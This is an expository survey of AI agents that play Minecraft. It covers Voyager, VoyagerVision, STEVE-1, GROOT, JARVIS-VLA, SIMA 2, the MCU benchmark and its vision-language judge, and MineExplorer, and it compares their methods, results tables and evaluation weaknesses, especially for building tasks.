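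A text-only agent could have checked more than this, because Mineflayer has a function that returns the block at any coordinates. A program could use it to confirm that a wall was four blocks high and had no holes, though not that it looked good.

### Building with human help

Wang and colleagues showed Voyager building a Nether portal and a house with human help. A person could replace the self-check by looking at the structure and telling GPT-4 what was wrong, and GPT-4 would revise the program. A person could also replace the curriculum by dividing the construction into steps for the agent to complete one by one.

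These demonstrations show that GPT-4 could write code to place blocks and correct it when someone described the mistake. People took over planning and judging the house, so the demonstrations don't show that the agent could do either. Wang and colleagues published pictures of the work in progress but didn't report a success rate or measure how much help the agent needed.

### VoyagerVision: adding screenshots

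By 2025, vision-language models could take over visual inspection. *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images. After each program ran, a camera at the agent's position took a screenshot, which went to the curriculum, the program writer and the self-check.

They also rewrote the prompts. The new curriculum encouraged building and made sure the agent carried at least 16 blocks of dirt to use as scaffolding. After finishing a structure, the agent had to move at least four blocks away, climb a two-block pillar of dirt and look back at its work. The self-check was to rely mainly on this view for building tasks.

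Smyth and Suglia asked the agent to build five structures: a wooden pole three blocks high, a wall four blocks high and four long, a staircase, a Nether portal, and a pyramid with three square tiers. For the last three, they also explained the design in the prompt. For example, the pyramid's tiers were to be six, four and two blocks wide, each centred on the one below. The agent tried every task five times in a completely flat world and five times on natural terrain, and the researchers checked its successes themselves.

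| Structure | Blocks in the finished structure | Successes in flat worlds | Successes on natural terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 3 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Staircase | 6 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Nether portal | 14 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Wall | 16 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Pyramid | 56 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The agent succeeded in 18 of 50 attempts, and 12 of those successes were in flat worlds. On natural terrain it often failed to find a level place to build, and it didn't change its approach after repeated failures. The self-check had counted 20 successes, and its only errors were two of the four pyramids it accepted.

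Smyth and Suglia were surprised that the agent did better on the staircase than on the wall, which they considered simpler. They suggest that the prompt helped by describing the staircase as three poles of different heights. The number of blocks could also explain the result, since the staircase needs only 6 and the wall needs 16. With ten attempts at each, we can't tell which difference mattered.

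These instructions are clear, even though they involve building. A program could have compared each pyramid with its description block by block, and would have rejected the two bad ones. The agent already had the designs for the small structures it failed at, so most of these failures came from carrying out the plan, and a few from judging the result. They don't show whether the agent understood what a palace is.

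In a second experiment, GPT-4o chose what to build. Over 12 runs of 50 iterations each, the agent completed an average of 2.75 different structures and succeeded in 39% of its building tasks. This time it did slightly better on natural terrain, at 45%, than in flat worlds, at 33%. Smyth and Suglia describe a manual check of the results for the five set tasks but not for these runs. Most of the structures were about as simple as the set tasks, possibly because the prompt asked for small steps and gave a three-block wooden pole as its example of a task.

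The original Voyager built a house with human help, and its prompt ruled out building tasks. Smyth and Suglia overlook this when they write that it was entirely incapable of building. VoyagerVision added screenshots and permission to build at the same time, and no experiment gave the agent permission without screenshots, so the study can't show how much the screenshots helped with building. They made little difference on collecting tasks. Switching to GPT-4o had already raised the number of iterations needed for a stone pickaxe from 11 to 19, and the agent still took 19 with screenshots. Smyth and Suglia suspect that prompts written for GPT-4 suited GPT-4o less well.

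They also identify several weaknesses in the loop. The agent could not break a large structure into stages, and it received a screenshot only after the whole program had run, when a mistake in the first row might already be under several more rows. It sometimes chose a poor viewpoint for its final look, and it kept trying to place crafting tables where the game doesn't allow them. Luban, another building agent, makes visual checks of the design central to its method.

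### Steve-Evolving: recording why a step failed

Voyager's library contains only programs that worked. If a task fails four times, the agent records the failure but not its cause. *MineEvolve* (2026) describes an agent (called Steve-Evolving in the paper's first version, from March 2026) that saves lessons from both successes and failures. Unlike Voyager's, its language model writes a list of steps, and a separate trained policy, STEVE-1, carries out most of them with a keyboard and mouse.

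Each step in the plan has a time limit and a test, such as having at least one oak log in the inventory. After the step, the agent saves a record

e = (z, y, Δs, Δv, f, p, ℓ),

where *z* is the step and *y* is whether it succeeded. Δ*s* and Δ*v* are the changes in the agent's state and its inventory. The last three entries are the type of failure *f*, an estimate of progress *p*, and a marker *ℓ* for whether the agent has stopped making headway.

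In the paper's example, an agent that has to collect an oak log keeps walking into a bank of dirt. Between two records it moves one block and gains no wood, and its progress scores are 0.05 and 0.04. This is recorded as being stuck on the way. A language model then uses the records to write a *remedy*, which says that if the agent is stuck and collecting nothing, it should clear the block in front of it or take another route. The model's prompt forbids general advice such as "be careful". The planner then keeps the completed steps and rewrites the rest so that the agent breaks the dirt before going for the log.

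The agent also saves the remedy for later, and finds it again in much the same way as Voyager finds programs. The March version scores each saved experience *e* against the current situation *c* by

ψ(c, e) = α · cos(E(c), E(e)) + β · δ(h(c), e).

The first term uses the embeddings *E* of the two to measure how similar they are in meaning. The second adds a bonus if conditions such as the terrain or the tool in hand match exactly. The coefficients α and β weight the two terms.

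The agent benefited more from lessons drawn from failures than from skills saved from successes. With Qwen3.5-Plus as the planner, it completed 55.4% of attempts at iron tasks and 17.1% at diamond tasks. Without the lessons from failures, these rates fell to 45.4% and 10.1%. Without the saved skills, they fell to 52.4% and 14.6%.

The tests cover 70 tasks from Zheng and colleagues' MCU benchmark, all in survival mode and starting with an empty inventory. The table shows success rates with two of the planners, Gemini 3 Pro from the paper's March version and GPT-5.5 from a later revision.

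| Group | Tasks | Examples | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 11 | Gather saplings, make wooden tools | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| Stone | 10 | Mine cobblestone, make stone tools | 94.2% | 94.8% |
| Iron | 16 | Mine iron ore, trade with villagers | 57.1% | 60.1% |
| Gold | 7 | Make golden food, repair golden tools | 14.6% | 16.7% |
| Redstone | 6 | Make components and basic circuits | 35.1% | 36.5% |
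| Diamond | 7 | Mine diamonds, make diamond tools | 15.8% | 18.9% |
| Armour | 13 | Make iron armour, repair a helmet | 28.4% | 29.0% |
| All | 70 | | 53.4% | 54.9% |

Human players completed every task. STEVE-1 without any planner scored 7.3%. Replacing the planner with a different one made little difference, and even Qwen3.5-Flash, a smaller model, reached 50.1% overall. The low scores on the later groups are therefore probably due more to difficulty carrying out the steps than to not knowing what to do.

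MCU also has building tasks, but this selection follows the technology tree and has no group for them. Three years after Voyager, the main test for this kind of agent was still whether it could obtain and use items. Steve-Evolving's diagnosis also depends on a test for each step, and nobody has a test for whether a palace looks right.

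## STEVE-1 and other policies that follow instructions with keyboard and mouse

Steve-Evolving relies on STEVE-1, a 2023 policy that plays from the screen alone and takes a sentence or a video clip as its instruction. It builds on VPT, which had no reliable way to take instructions. Since 2025, researchers have built such agents from much larger models that already handle text and images, but they still test the agents mostly on mining, fighting and crafting.

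### What VPT learned from unlabelled video

The helper model that labelled VPT's videos is an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers an action from its effect. If the whole view swings to the right between two frames, the player moved the mouse to the right, whatever they were planning. A policy also has to infer the player's plan. Baker and colleagues found that the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a policy trained on the same recordings. It predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly on recordings held back from training.

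The team found its videos by searching for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners", which returned about 270,000 hours. It then trained a filter to remove footage with logos or a player's face on the screen, and footage from game modes other than survival, which left the 70,000 hours it used. The filter suited an agent that had to play in survival mode, but it also removed footage of building in creative mode.

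In hour-long games with no instruction, the resulting policy chopped trees, made planks, swam, hunted animals, ate berries and took items from chests in villages. It made 0.19 crafting tables per game on average, while the hired players made 5.44. It also learned to pillar jump, which means repeatedly jumping and placing a block underneath to rise on a column.

Baker and colleagues then continued training the policy on recordings of people who had ten minutes to build a basic house, mainly from wood, sand and dirt. Afterward, the policy made 59 times as many planks and, for the first time, wooden and stone tools. The team wanted to improve its crafting and measured only what it collected and crafted, so these results don't show whether it ever built a house.

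The version trained by reinforcement learning had a clear goal and did much better. It made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of ten-minute games and found diamonds in almost 20%. Human players with the same objective did so in 57% and 15% of games. However, they made the final item, a diamond pickaxe, in 12% of games, compared with 2.5% for the policy.

### How STEVE-1 takes an instruction

In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) wanted to make VPT follow instructions without paying people to describe thousands of hours of play. They used *hindsight relabelling*, which treats whatever the player ended up doing as if it had been the goal. If a player walks up to a tree and breaks a log, the clip of the log breaking becomes the goal for the steps that led to it.

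The procedure picks a random moment 15 to 200 steps ahead in a recording, at most ten seconds later. MineCLIP turns the last 16 frames before that moment into an embedding *z*, and every step up to that moment gets *z* as its goal. The procedure then repeats from there. Because the goal changes every few seconds, training also covers switching from one task to another.

VPT turns each frame into a list of numbers *x<sub>t</sub>* before it chooses an action. STEVE-1 adds the goal at this point:

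x<sub>t</sub> → x<sub>t</sub> + Wz + b,

where training sets *W* and *b*. The policy then learns by behaviour cloning as before, minimising

−log p(a<sub>t</sub> | o<sub>1</sub>, …, o<sub>t</sub>, z<sub>1</sub>, …, z<sub>t</sub>).

The only change from VPT's formula is that the prediction now depends on the goals as well as the frames.

A policy trained this way expects the embedding of a video, but a person usually has a sentence. MineCLIP puts a sentence close to the clips that match it, though not in quite the same place. A second, much smaller network called the *prior* therefore takes the sentence's embedding and generates a likely video embedding. If *y* is the text and *τ* the play that follows, the two networks together give

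p(τ | y) = p(z | y) · p(τ | z),

with *z* drawn from the prior. To train the prior, the team labelled 2,000 clips by hand, each less than a second long. GPT-3.5 wrote another 8,000 instructions, and MineCLIP picked out the five closest clips for each of the 10,000. Lifshitz and colleagues also retrained the prior without any instruction containing "dirt" or "dig", and the agent could still dig holes on request. Most of its grasp of language must therefore come from MineCLIP.

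Even with a goal, the policy often carried on doing what players usually do. The team corrected this with *classifier-free guidance*, a technique from image generation. During training they hid the goal 10% of the time, so the same network could also predict actions without one. At run time it makes both predictions and combines them:

logits = (1 + λ) · f(o, z) − λ · f(o).

Logits are the scores that the network converts into probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the correction. If λ is 6, an action that scores 2 with the goal and 1 without it ends up with 7 × 2 − 6 × 1 = 8, while an action that scores 2 either way stays at 2. The formula favours actions that the goal makes more likely over those players would take anyway. Values of λ between 5 and 7 worked best, and the agent collected 15 times as much wood as it did without guidance.

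All of this cost about $60 in computing, because VPT and MineCLIP already existed.

### What STEVE-1 could and couldn't do

Lifshitz and colleagues tested 11 short tasks, including chopping a tree, looking at the sky, swimming and opening the inventory. They ran each instruction in ten games of two and a half minutes. With a suitable written instruction, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt and 4.9 times as much wood as VPT did with no instruction. VPT's default behavior wasn't aimed at collecting dirt, so the dirt figure mainly shows that people could now steer the policy.

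The wording made a large difference. "Get dirt" produced 9.2 blocks of dirt on average, and "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt" produced 26.7. The extra words would tell a person almost nothing new, but they probably moved the embedding closer to those of digging clips. The agent also tended to do something similar to the instructed task rather than the exact task. After a video of someone punching a cow, it might run to the nearest animal and punch that.

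Two further tasks, building a tower and making wooden planks, each from an empty inventory, needed more than one step. The agent almost never succeeded when it received only the final goal. The researchers then split each task into two steps. For the tower, they prompted the agent with a clip of getting dirt for 75 seconds, then with a clip of tower-building for another 75. The agent built a tower in 50% of games with this method and made planks in 70% with a similar sequence.

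The "tower" is a column of dirt with the agent on top, much like VPT's pillar jump. People also chose the two goals and when to switch between them, so the agent never had to work out that a tower needs dirt or check that it had enough. Lifshitz and colleagues count 12 of the 13 tasks as reliably completed, but say that STEVE-1 could not build a house or find a diamond. It struggled even with boats and bookcases.

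### GROOT: showing the agent a video

STEVE-1's goal is a picture of the end result. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *GROOT* that a picture of a finished house doesn't show how someone built it. Their agent instead takes a video of somebody doing the task. In one test, the agent had to dig three blocks down and then seal the space overhead. The last frames of a video of this task would show little except dirt in the dark, but the whole video shows the player digging, switching items and placing the block above.

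A sentence could describe all this too, but a policy can learn from such sentences only if somebody has written them for a great many recordings. GROOT needs no text. During training, an encoder watches a whole stretch of play and compresses it into a goal *g*. The policy sees the same stretch one frame at a time and uses *g* to predict the player's actions. Training minimises

λ<sub>BC</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> −log π(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>t</sub>, g) + λ<sub>KL</sub> Σ<sub>τ</sub> D<sub>KL</sub>( q(g | s<sub>0</sub>, …, s<sub>T</sub>) ‖ p(g | s<sub>0</sub>, …, s<sub>τ</sub>) ).

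The *s* are frames, and the two coefficients λ weight the terms. The first sum is behaviour cloning with a goal. The second compares the goal the encoder extracts from the whole stretch with the goal another encoder predicts from the beginning alone. Without the second sum, *g* could store details that are no use in a different world. For example, a player holding an axe in front of a tree may chop it down or walk past, and *g* should record that choice rather than the position of every leaf. Adding the second sum doubled the amount of seagrass the agent collected and increased the amount of wood by half, but made little difference to its use of a bow.

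Cai and colleagues tested GROOT on 30 tasks, using example videos from a different landscape. Ten players compared 30-second recordings of the agents. GROOT was rated far below people but above the best version of STEVE-1, by a margin equivalent to winning about 70% of comparisons. Its advantage was largest on building and tool-use tasks. STEVE-1 was better at crafting, which Cai and colleagues attributed to how common crafting is in the training data.

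In small building tasks, GROOT completed a snow golem in 60% of attempts and made obsidian, a rock that forms where water meets lava, in 50%. Although it had been given the right procedure, it often failed because it couldn't distinguish the small pictures of buckets, snow and pumpkins, and picked up the wrong item.

The team also had GROOT look for diamonds by giving it two 6.4-second videos in sequence. The first showed a player digging down from the surface, and the second showed tunnelling at a constant depth. GROOT found diamonds in 16% of 25 games. STEVE-1, prompted with its own clips, dug down quickly but kept digging until it hit the unbreakable rock at the bottom of the world, and found none.

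A video makes an instruction more precise, but somebody has to do the task first. This works well for a golem, since everybody wants the same golem. For a palace, a person would have to design and build one on camera, and the agent would then have a demonstration to copy instead of an abstract goal. A video can also be ambiguous, and Cai and colleagues found that GROOT's success depended heavily on which example they chose.

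### Why this training favours short, common behaviour

Most of STEVE-1's training data came from players hired by OpenAI, split equally among three assignments, two of which were building houses. About half of all its training frames therefore show people working on a house, so a lack of such footage doesn't explain why STEVE-1 couldn't build one.

BASALT's human players needed nearly 8,000 actions to build a village house. Relabelling cuts that work into pieces of ten seconds or less, or about 40 pieces in a row. Each piece gets its own ending as its goal, perhaps a close view of some planks with one more plank than before. The policy can learn how to add a plank to a wall, but none of its goals contains the house that the player had in mind.

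Lifshitz and colleagues tried longer pieces, with limits of 300 and 400 steps, and got worse results than with 200. A clip of what happened two seconds later almost determines which keys the player pressed. A clip of the finished house shows it from only one side, and when the player has built half of the first wall, that clip is compatible with a huge number of next actions.

The text labels have the same gap. A person labelling a clip of less than a second can write "place a plank" but can't describe a building with two floors and a courtyard, because the clip doesn't show one. To learn to follow "build a sandstone palace", a policy would need many examples of that instruction paired with the thousands of actions that built a palace. VPT and STEVE-1 had no such data. Behaviour cloning also gives the highest probability to what people do most. Nearly every survival game begins with chopping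 a tree, but sandstone palaces are rare and can look very different from one another.

A planner could in principle split the task of building a palace into hundreds of short goals, but it would have to supply the whole design, and STEVE-1's goals convey designs poorly. For example, a clip of somebody placing sandstone doesn't specify which of two neighbouring spaces to fill, and a wall built one space out of position still looks much like the clip.

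The dataset *AceAction-5M* (2026) divides recorded play from several 3D games into subtasks, each with a place to reach, a start and an end, and the key presses and mouse movements in between. A policy can learn from this when to move on to the next step, whereas STEVE-1 used a fixed timer.

### Larger models with the same controls

*JARVIS-VLA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, about 28 times the size of STEVE-1. It reassigns 51 rarely used entries in the model's vocabulary to key presses and mouse movements, so the model plays by outputting those entries. Researchers call this a *vision-language-action model*.

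The team first trained the model on about 277,000 pieces of text about Minecraft, then on screenshots with captions, questions and the locations of objects. Finally, the model learned to imitate players from recorded actions. The team tested it on tasks from MCU, with at least five tasks in each group and 30 attempts at each task. The table gives the average success rates, in percent, from these tests in March 2025.

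| Policy | Mining | Killing | Crafting | Smelting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1 | 54 | 38 | 57 | 33 |
| GROOT | 67 | 52 | 40 | 30 |
| Qwen2-VL, trained on the test tasks only | 79 | 84 | 60 | 7 |
| JARVIS-VLA | 88 | 95 | 77 | 70 |

The comparison is uneven because Li and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL and JARVIS-VLA on more than 100 recordings of each test task, but ran STEVE-1 and GROOT as they were. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows. JARVIS-VLA's extra training raised the success rate for smelting from 7% to 70%, but made much less difference to mining and killing. Smelting requires the agent to drag the right items to the right slots of a furnace menu, so small errors in reading the screen matter more. The four groups of tasks did not include building.

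JARVIS-VLA goes straight from the picture and the instruction to key presses. Other agents insert a step between them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *OpenHA*, describe such a hierarchical agent as two choices,

A ~ π<sub>high</sub>(· | obs, ins) and a ~ π<sub>low</sub>(· | obs, A),

where *obs* is the current picture and *ins* the instruction. A large model chooses an intermediate action *A*, and a small policy turns it into key presses *a*. The intermediate action could be a movement such as "turn left", a code that the system has learned from recordings, or a verb with a position on the screen, such as mining the oak log at (100, 200). The last kind spares the small policy from having to know what an oak log is.

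The team compared these options on a large set of Minecraft tasks and found that none was best for everything. In their own agent, one model first writes the intermediate action and then the key presses, treating the first as a thought that guides the second:

P(A, a | ins, obs) = P(A | ins, obs) · P(a | ins, obs, A).

They trained it on several kinds of intermediate action, and it had a higher overall success rate than models that specialised in one kind. The published benchmark has more than 800 tasks. The paper's examples of its method are chopping trees, mining logs and walking up to sheep, not building. Specifying the target as a position on the screen works well for these tasks because the target is already in view. A builder also has to aim at places where there is nothing yet and find the same place again after turning round.

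Work in 2026 has continued to build on JARVIS-VLA. *GROW* follows JARVIS-VLA's rules for what the agent sees and chooses actions four steps at a time. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (October 2026) reuses JARVIS-VLA's training data about the game and gives the model separate vocabularies for turning the view and for moving the cursor in a menu.

### SIMA 2 in a game it had not trained on

All the policies so far were trained on Minecraft play. *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) tested whether training on other games carries over to Minecraft. The team trained a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on keyboard-and-mouse play from seven commercial games and three research environments. They then evaluated it on 50 of MineDojo's programmatic tasks, with 15 starting situations for each. Gemini's training data presumably included a good deal of text about Minecraft, but SIMA 2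 was not trained on Minecraft play.

SIMA 2 had some success on 26 of the 50 tasks, including collecting coal and logs and fighting zombies. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, had some success on only two, collecting dirt and fighting a spider. The team also tested people who played video games but had never played Minecraft, and they succeeded in about 19% of their first attempts at 16 of the tasks. The 19% is a share of attempts, while the 26 counts tasks with any success, so these figures don't show whether SIMA 2 did better than the beginners.

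The researchers also tried Gemini models without the training in games. Across the ten training environments, Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. Many of these tasks are as simple as gathering wood, which both models could surely have explained in words. These 2025 models struggled mostly with turning an instruction they understood into the right movements.

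The 50 Minecraft tasks came from MineDojo's combat, harvest and tech tree groups, so none involved building. In another game, SIMA 2 built a campfire by following instructions from Gemini Pro, which read a diagram of the steps. SIMA 2 gathered wood and stone, opened a build menu, selected the game's ready-made campfire and placed it.

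## Minecraft Universe (MCU): scoring open-ended tasks automatically

Google DeepMind tested SIMA 2 in Minecraft only on tasks that code can check. Minecraft Universe (MCU), a 2025 benchmark, also includes tasks such as building a house or a waterfall, and uses a vision-language model to score videos of the attempts. Zheng and colleagues report 91.5% agreement between the model and people. If that held for buildings, researchers could score thousands of them without human raters.

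### The task list

MCU has 3,452 *atomic tasks* in 11 categories and 41 subcategories, covering activities such as mining, combat, building, trading and redstone. *Towards Evaluating Generalist Agents*, an earlier version of the same work by Zheng and colleagues, defines an atomic task by its goal alone, so "mine stone" is one task whether the agent has a wooden or a stone pickaxe and whether or not it is raining.

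The team took tasks from earlier benchmarks and the Minecraft wiki, and brainstormed others with language models and a university Minecraft club. It also generated tasks from the game's data, including one for crafting each item a player can craft. Most of the tasks come from the wiki and the game data, and these are probably clear instructions. The team removed tasks it considered too hard for human players, including "highly complex architectures", which might rule out building a sandstone palace.

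Researchers can join atomic tasks with "and" or "or", or add conditions such as starting without tools. One combined task is "Find melon AND mine lodestone". For a task of the form "*a* and *b*, or *c*", the judge's score is

max((a + b)/2, c),

so an agent that scores 0.4 on *a*, 0.8 on *b* and 0.5 on *c* gets 0.6. Combining tasks this way makes the work longer but no more open. The melon and the lodestone have nothing to do with each other, whereas the walls, towers and roof of a palace have to fit together.

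### Preparing a world for each task

Agents play MCU in survival mode with a keyboard and mouse, but they rarely have to gather everything themselves. GPT-4o writes game commands that supply the materials and put any necessary creatures nearby. Its prompt asks for more material than the task needs, because language models often get quantities wrong, and for one or two related items that the agent may not need. CraftJarvis' *Quick benchmark*, a guide from the group that maintains MCU's software, shows the result for "Build a waterfall in your Minecraft world." The agent gets three buckets of water, 64 blocks each of stone and dirt, and a shovel. (The command for the shovel would fail, because Minecraft has wooden and iron shovels but no item called just "shovel".)

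A Mineflayer program checks that a task is solvable by attempting it for up to 60 seconds. If the program fails, GPT-4o receives the error and revises the commands. In the earlier version, Zheng and colleagues say that more than 95% of the tasks are solvable. Their example program crafts an item, which either appears in the inventory or doesn't. Checking a house would require a coded definition of a house, so this method works best for tasks where a VLM judge is least necessary.

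Each task also has harder versions with more distractions. In the simple version of the cake-crafting task, the agent already has the crafting table in its hand. In harder versions, the table is somewhere in the inventory and the agent is holding other items. Zheng and colleagues also moved a bed from open ground into a furnished room, where GROOT mistook something else for the bed or left the room.

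MCU varies the starting conditions because agents can do much better in situations they trained on than in new ones. In its experiments, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to hunt sheep needed about 10 million different starting states to close this gap, and even then it didn't learn to look behind itself for sheep.

### From an instruction to a score

A language model first turns the instruction into criteria under six fixed headings. Its prompt includes an example for building a house. In that example, task progress means four walls, a roof and a door, and creative attempts might include furniture or an unusually shaped room. The VLM judge then receives these criteria and every 30th frame of the video, or one frame per 1.5 seconds of play. Under each heading, it must cite evidence from the video before it gives a score from 0 to 1. Scores of 0.1 to 0.3 mean the agent's behaviour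 barely fits the criteria, scores of 0.4 to 0.6 mean it partly fits, and scores of 0.7 to 0.9 mean it mostly fits.

Zheng and colleagues publish the judge's assessment of one attempt to build a snow golem. The steps to look for were presumably stacking two snow blocks, adding a carved pumpkin and getting a golem.

| Heading | What it covers | What the judge reported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task progress | The steps needed to finish | Two snow blocks with a pumpkin on top, but no golem | Partial |
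| Action control | Avoiding irrelevant actions | Unnecessary snow blocks around the stack | Barely |
| Error recognition | Noticing and fixing mistakes | The agent left the pumpkin where it was | Barely |
| Creative attempts | Anything inventive | None | None |
| Efficiency | Time and wasted effort | Too long, and no golem | Barely |
| Material use | Choosing and using materials | The right materials, used badly | Partial |

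At 0.5 for each "partial" and 0.2 for each "barely", the failed attempt still averages 0.27. The judge's explanation is also incomplete, because two snow blocks with a carved pumpkin on top do become a golem if the pumpkin is placed last. Either the agent placed the blocks in the wrong order or the judge misread the picture, and the judge's evidence doesn't show which. A line of code could have confirmed that there was no golem.

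Scoring a house depends more on the judge, but the scoring headings leave out much of what makes a house good. The scoring prompt excludes artistic quality from task progress. The "creative attempts" heading covers whether the agent tried something inventive, not whether it worked. In the example criteria for digging holes, switching between a pickaxe and bare hands can count as creative.

### Testing the judge against people

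To test the judge, the team collected more than 500 videos of agents and people attempting 60 tasks, and hired 20 experienced players for an hour each. The players compared pairs of videos under each heading, and could call a tie or reject both. The agreement figures cover only pairs with a clear winner, as in the comparison with MineCLIP.

The earlier version reports F1 scores by heading: 80 for task progress, 86 for error recognition, 91 for material use, 92 for efficiency, 96 for action control and 100 for creativity. Their average is 90.8, close to the 91.5% in the published abstract. The judge was therefore least reliable on task progress, which is what most readers would want to know.

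Written criteria usually improved the judge's F1 score, raising it from 73 to 85 on building and from 49 to 73 on collecting materials, but they lowered it from 100 to 58 on using tools. The judge scored 62 on crafting, where Zheng and colleagues suggest that it misses small details and that more frames would help.

The judge's perfect score for creativity is less impressive than it sounds, because the agents rarely did anything creative and pairs in which neither did would end in ties. CraftJarvis' *Automatic Evaluation Pipeline* gives an example in which one agent builds a wooden gate with two pillars and an arch, while the other leaves its arch unfinished. The judge prefers the finished gate but calls creativity a tie because neither gate has any decoration. In the remaining pairs, the judge may well have compared a decorated structure with a plain one, or a person's work with an agent's.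 The study doesn't test the much harder task of choosing between two attractive palaces.

The agents' published scores come from rating one video at a time, which is harder than picking the better of two. In the earlier version, the judge's overall ratings and people's had a Kendall's τ of 0.78. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that both rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so 0.78 means about 89% in the same order if there are no ties. For creativity alone, Zheng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.63 in the published version. That is high enough to be useful for comparing averages over many attempts, but too low to trust the score of any one building.

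The judge can also reward the wrong thing. On nine tasks, scores for material use rose slightly in the harder versions while most other scores fell. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to agents trying out more of the extra items they were given, which doesn't show that they chose materials well. The judge may also score error recognition inconsistently when an agent makes no mistakes. In one comparison of two towers, it preferred the agent that had made none. But when rating a single video, it must give 0 for behaviour unrelated to a criterion, so the same kind of agent could score 0.

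MCU's judge, like MineCLIP, may score a house without ever being shown its back or inside. MCU's waterfall instruction doesn't ask the agent to show what it built, as BASALT's instructions do. The study also didn't train an agent to maximize the judge's scores, so it can't show whether they would stay reliable under such training.

### Scores for VPT, STEVE-1 and GROOT

The next table combines two sets of tests. The earlier version of the paper used 30 atomic and 5 combined tasks, with ten attempts at each of three levels of difficulty. The published version introduced MCU-Turbo, a standard selection of 80 atomic and 20 combined tasks. All scores are averages out of 100. VPT appears twice, before and after further training by reinforcement learning.

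| Policy | Instruction | Progress, 35 tasks | Creativity, 35 tasks | Progress, Turbo simple | Progress, Turbo hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT (cloning) | None | 34.5 | 6.4 | 29.1 | 23.0 |
| VPT (reinforcement) | None | 34.6 | 3.6 | 25.9 | 21.0 |
| STEVE-1 | Text | 41.8 | 7.9 | 31.4 | 23.1 |
| GROOT | Video | 48.4 | 9.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| JARVIS-VLA | Text | Not tested | Not tested | 25.6 | 20.9 |

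VPT can't take instructions, yet on the hard tasks it scored within 0.1 points of STEVE-1. The judge evidently gives a good deal of credit for what a player would do anyway with the items in hand and the target nearby. MCU-Turbo's averages are therefore a poor measure of how well these policies follow instructions. JARVIS-VLA scored below STEVE-1, although it had easily beaten STEVE-1 on tasks for which it had more than 100 recordings each. That advantage apparently didn't extend to a wider range of tasks.

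STEVE-1's progress score was 38.4 on programmatic tasks and 22.6 on creative ones. Oddly, its creativity score was also higher on the programmatic tasks, at 7.7 compared with 4.7. A low creativity score can just mean that the agent did very little.

Results are less consistent for individual kinds of task. In the earlier version, agents did well at finding a forest and mining grass but worse at crafting and building, and every agent failed to build a Nether portal. Yet the judge's progress scores for the portal averaged 81 in the simple version and 50 in the hard one, which shows why progress shouldn't be read as a success rate. From the simple version to the hard one, average progress rose from 56 to 60 for mining iron ore and from 50 to 65 for mining dirt, but fell from 25 to 20 for fighting a skeleton. An unfinished portal frame can evidently score higher than a lost fight. These averages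 seem to come from only three to five ratings each, too few to rank building against mining or combat.

Zheng and colleagues ran a larger comparison of single and combined tasks, using 90 atomic tasks in their hard versions and 60 combined tasks in their simple ones. STEVE-1 did worse on the combined tasks even though the conditions were easier. The team suspects that the longer instructions were too unlike the short ones in its training. If so, STEVE-1 failed at understanding the instructions, before any planning or building.

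### MineExplorer: leaving out the steps

*MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) goes back to coded tests but leaves some steps out of the instructions. The agent gets a goal and has to work out the missing steps from what it sees. For example, the instruction may tell it to mine a block without mentioning that it must first prepare a tool.

Claude Opus 4.6 filtered 3,382 MCU tasks, removing those that require special knowledge of Minecraft, such as the recipe for a piston. It kept the task of mining ore because people who have never played can work out how to do it. A team of Claude agents then used the remaining 1,497 tasks to design small scenes with one to four linked tasks, or *hops*. People checked 1,039 of these scenes and kept 813. The same procedure with a single agent produced usable scenes only 44% of the time.

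Each hop has a *milestone*, a rule that reads the game's state. Depending on the task, code may check whether an item is in the inventory, whether the agent is near an object and facing it, or whether a creature has disappeared from an area. Ju and colleagues also calculate a difficulty score,

d = ‖Φ<sup>T</sup>B‖<sub>F</sub> / √(|V| · |C|).

Φ records which of 14 capabilities each task needs, such as recognising objects, reasoning about causes or jumping. *B* records which tasks depend on which, |V| is the number of tasks and |C| is 14. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Two unrelated tasks that need the same four capabilities have a combined difficulty of √8/√28, or 0.53. If one must come before the other, the earlier task's requirements also count towards the later task, and the difficulty rises to √20/√28, or 0.85.

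In the tests, published in May 2026, 18 models played from screenshots for up to three minutes per scene, with the last 20 frames as memory. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which they completed the final goal.

| Model | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7 | 32.7 | 20.7 | 12.3 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.2 | 28.7 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 37.0 |
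| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6 | 20.1 | 13.8 | 5.8 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.8 | 12.2 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 21.3 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 45.0 | 8.7 | 12.4 | 3.3 | 19.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 2.6 | 18.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 22.3 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 8.1 |

The other ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, scored between 9.5% and 18.8% overall. Claude Opus 4.6 may have had an advantage, because it helped design the scenes and the people who checked the scenes watched its attempts. Ju and colleagues argue that coded milestones and human checks reduce this risk.

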